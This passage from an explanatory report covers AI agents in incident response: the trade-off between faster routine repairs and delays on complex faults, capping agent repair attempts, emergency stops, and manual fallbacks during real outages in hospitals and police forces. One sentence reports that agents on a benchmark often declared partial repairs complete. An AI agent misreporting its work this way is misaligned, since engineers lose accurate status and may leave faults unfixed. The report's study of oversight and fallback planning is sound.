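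Better evidence would compare the total loss with and without agents. Suppose agents respond first to 1,000 incidents and repair 950 of them, each 20 minutes sooner than an engineer would have, saving 19,000 minutes. If they delay recovery in the other 50, the delay has to average 380 minutes to cancel the gain. But if those 50 are complex incidents, and each minute of them costs the company 100 times as much as a minute of a routine one, an average delay of 3.8 minutes is enough. A company's average repair time could therefore fall while its total losses rise.

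Researchers could test Hochstein's prediction by introducing the same difficult fault into two copies of a system. One team of engineers would start immediately, and the other would take over after an agent had tried and failed. If the second team regularly took longer, even with the agent's notes, that would support Hochstein. If the notes saved more time than the failed repairs added, that would support Tane. The researchers would also have to record how often agents hand over a problem they can't solve. On the Incident-Arena benchmark, agents that had done only part of a repair usually declared it complete, which supports Hochstein on this point.

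Until such results exist, a company can limit how many repairs an agent may attempt. After two failures, for example, the control layer could withdraw the agent's permission to act and call an engineer. She could also use an emergency stop like Google's before investigating, so that the system doesn't keep changing while she studies it.

### Working by hand

People who stop an AI controller may have to do its work themselves. The Microsoft outage showed how organisations cope without software they use all day, though most of them had lost email and calendars rather than an AI controller.

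England's National Health Service (NHS) turned to "other IT systems or paper records", according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. Police forces asked people to report crimes by phone because online forms weren't reaching them, Whittaker reports in *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools*. In Toronto, a hospital group declared an infrastructure emergency and asked patients with urgent questions to call its main line. Some Japanese companies seemingly went back to fax machines, according to Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage*.

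British politicians disagreed about how well this worked. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that he wasn't aware of any delays in the NHS, while the opposition said that at least 47 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, had reported difficulties (Quinn, *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims*). Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that hospitals had rescheduled some operations, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026). zougla.gr's *Ψηφιακό ντόμινο από το μπλακ άουτ της Microsoft* relays a BBC journalist's report that problems with electronic diaries had led to cancellations, including some caesarean appointments. There were probably some delays, but none of these accounts gives a number.

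The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 caused more trouble for family doctors than for most hospitals. Most hospitals could keep treating patients because their clinical systems still worked, but family doctors lost access to their patients' notes. Computer Weekly's *Global Microsoft outage hits NHS GP IT system* reports that 58 per cent of British practices used the affected records system and that many had to turn patients away, even though the NHS had plans for paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Blank paper forms could not replace the patients' medical histories.

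The American hospital group Mass General Brigham lost the use of its computers at more than 12 hospitals during a network outage in 2026. Staff switched to paper and kept most care going, but some elective outpatient procedures stopped. One patient couldn't move to a recovery centre because staff couldn't complete the electronic documents, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026).

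Manual work usually needs more staff. Suppose five people process 600 referrals a day at 4 minutes each, which fills five eight-hour shifts. If the computers fail for a day and each referral takes 12 minutes by phone and on paper, they can process only 200 that day, leaving 400. When the computers return, the backlog takes about 27 hours of staff time, and typing in the paper records at 3 minutes each takes another 10. Two extra people would clear this in a little over two days. Without extra staff, the backlog would remain until demand fell. Family doctors faced a similar problem after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when their union warned that normal service couldn't resume immediately (ITV News, *NHS warns of ‘delays’ as services recover from CrowdStrike IT outage*, 2024).

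Staff also need practice, since unused skills fade. A drill should last long enough to expose problems such as a shortage of forms or a phone list stored on the server that is down. It should also include the return to normal, because departments may hold different versions of a patient's record until someone enters the paper notes. Mass General Brigham's procedures cover this step, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham experiencing network outage* (2026). For AI agents, the equivalent records are an up-to-date list of what each agent does and written instructions for doing it without the agent.

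The manual fallback may depend on the same infrastructure as the system it replaces. Many British services relied on the telephone in November 2026, but Britain is due to retire its traditional landline network by the end of January 2027. The replacement runs over broadband, so a network failure or power cut could disable someone's email and home phone at the same time.

A company that relies heavily on agents may not have enough people to take over their work if it stops them all at once. If agents resolve 95 of every 100 incidents, stopping them leaves the engineers with 20 times as many to handle. The company can reduce the load by postponing software releases, but it still needs enough engineers to keep essential services running.
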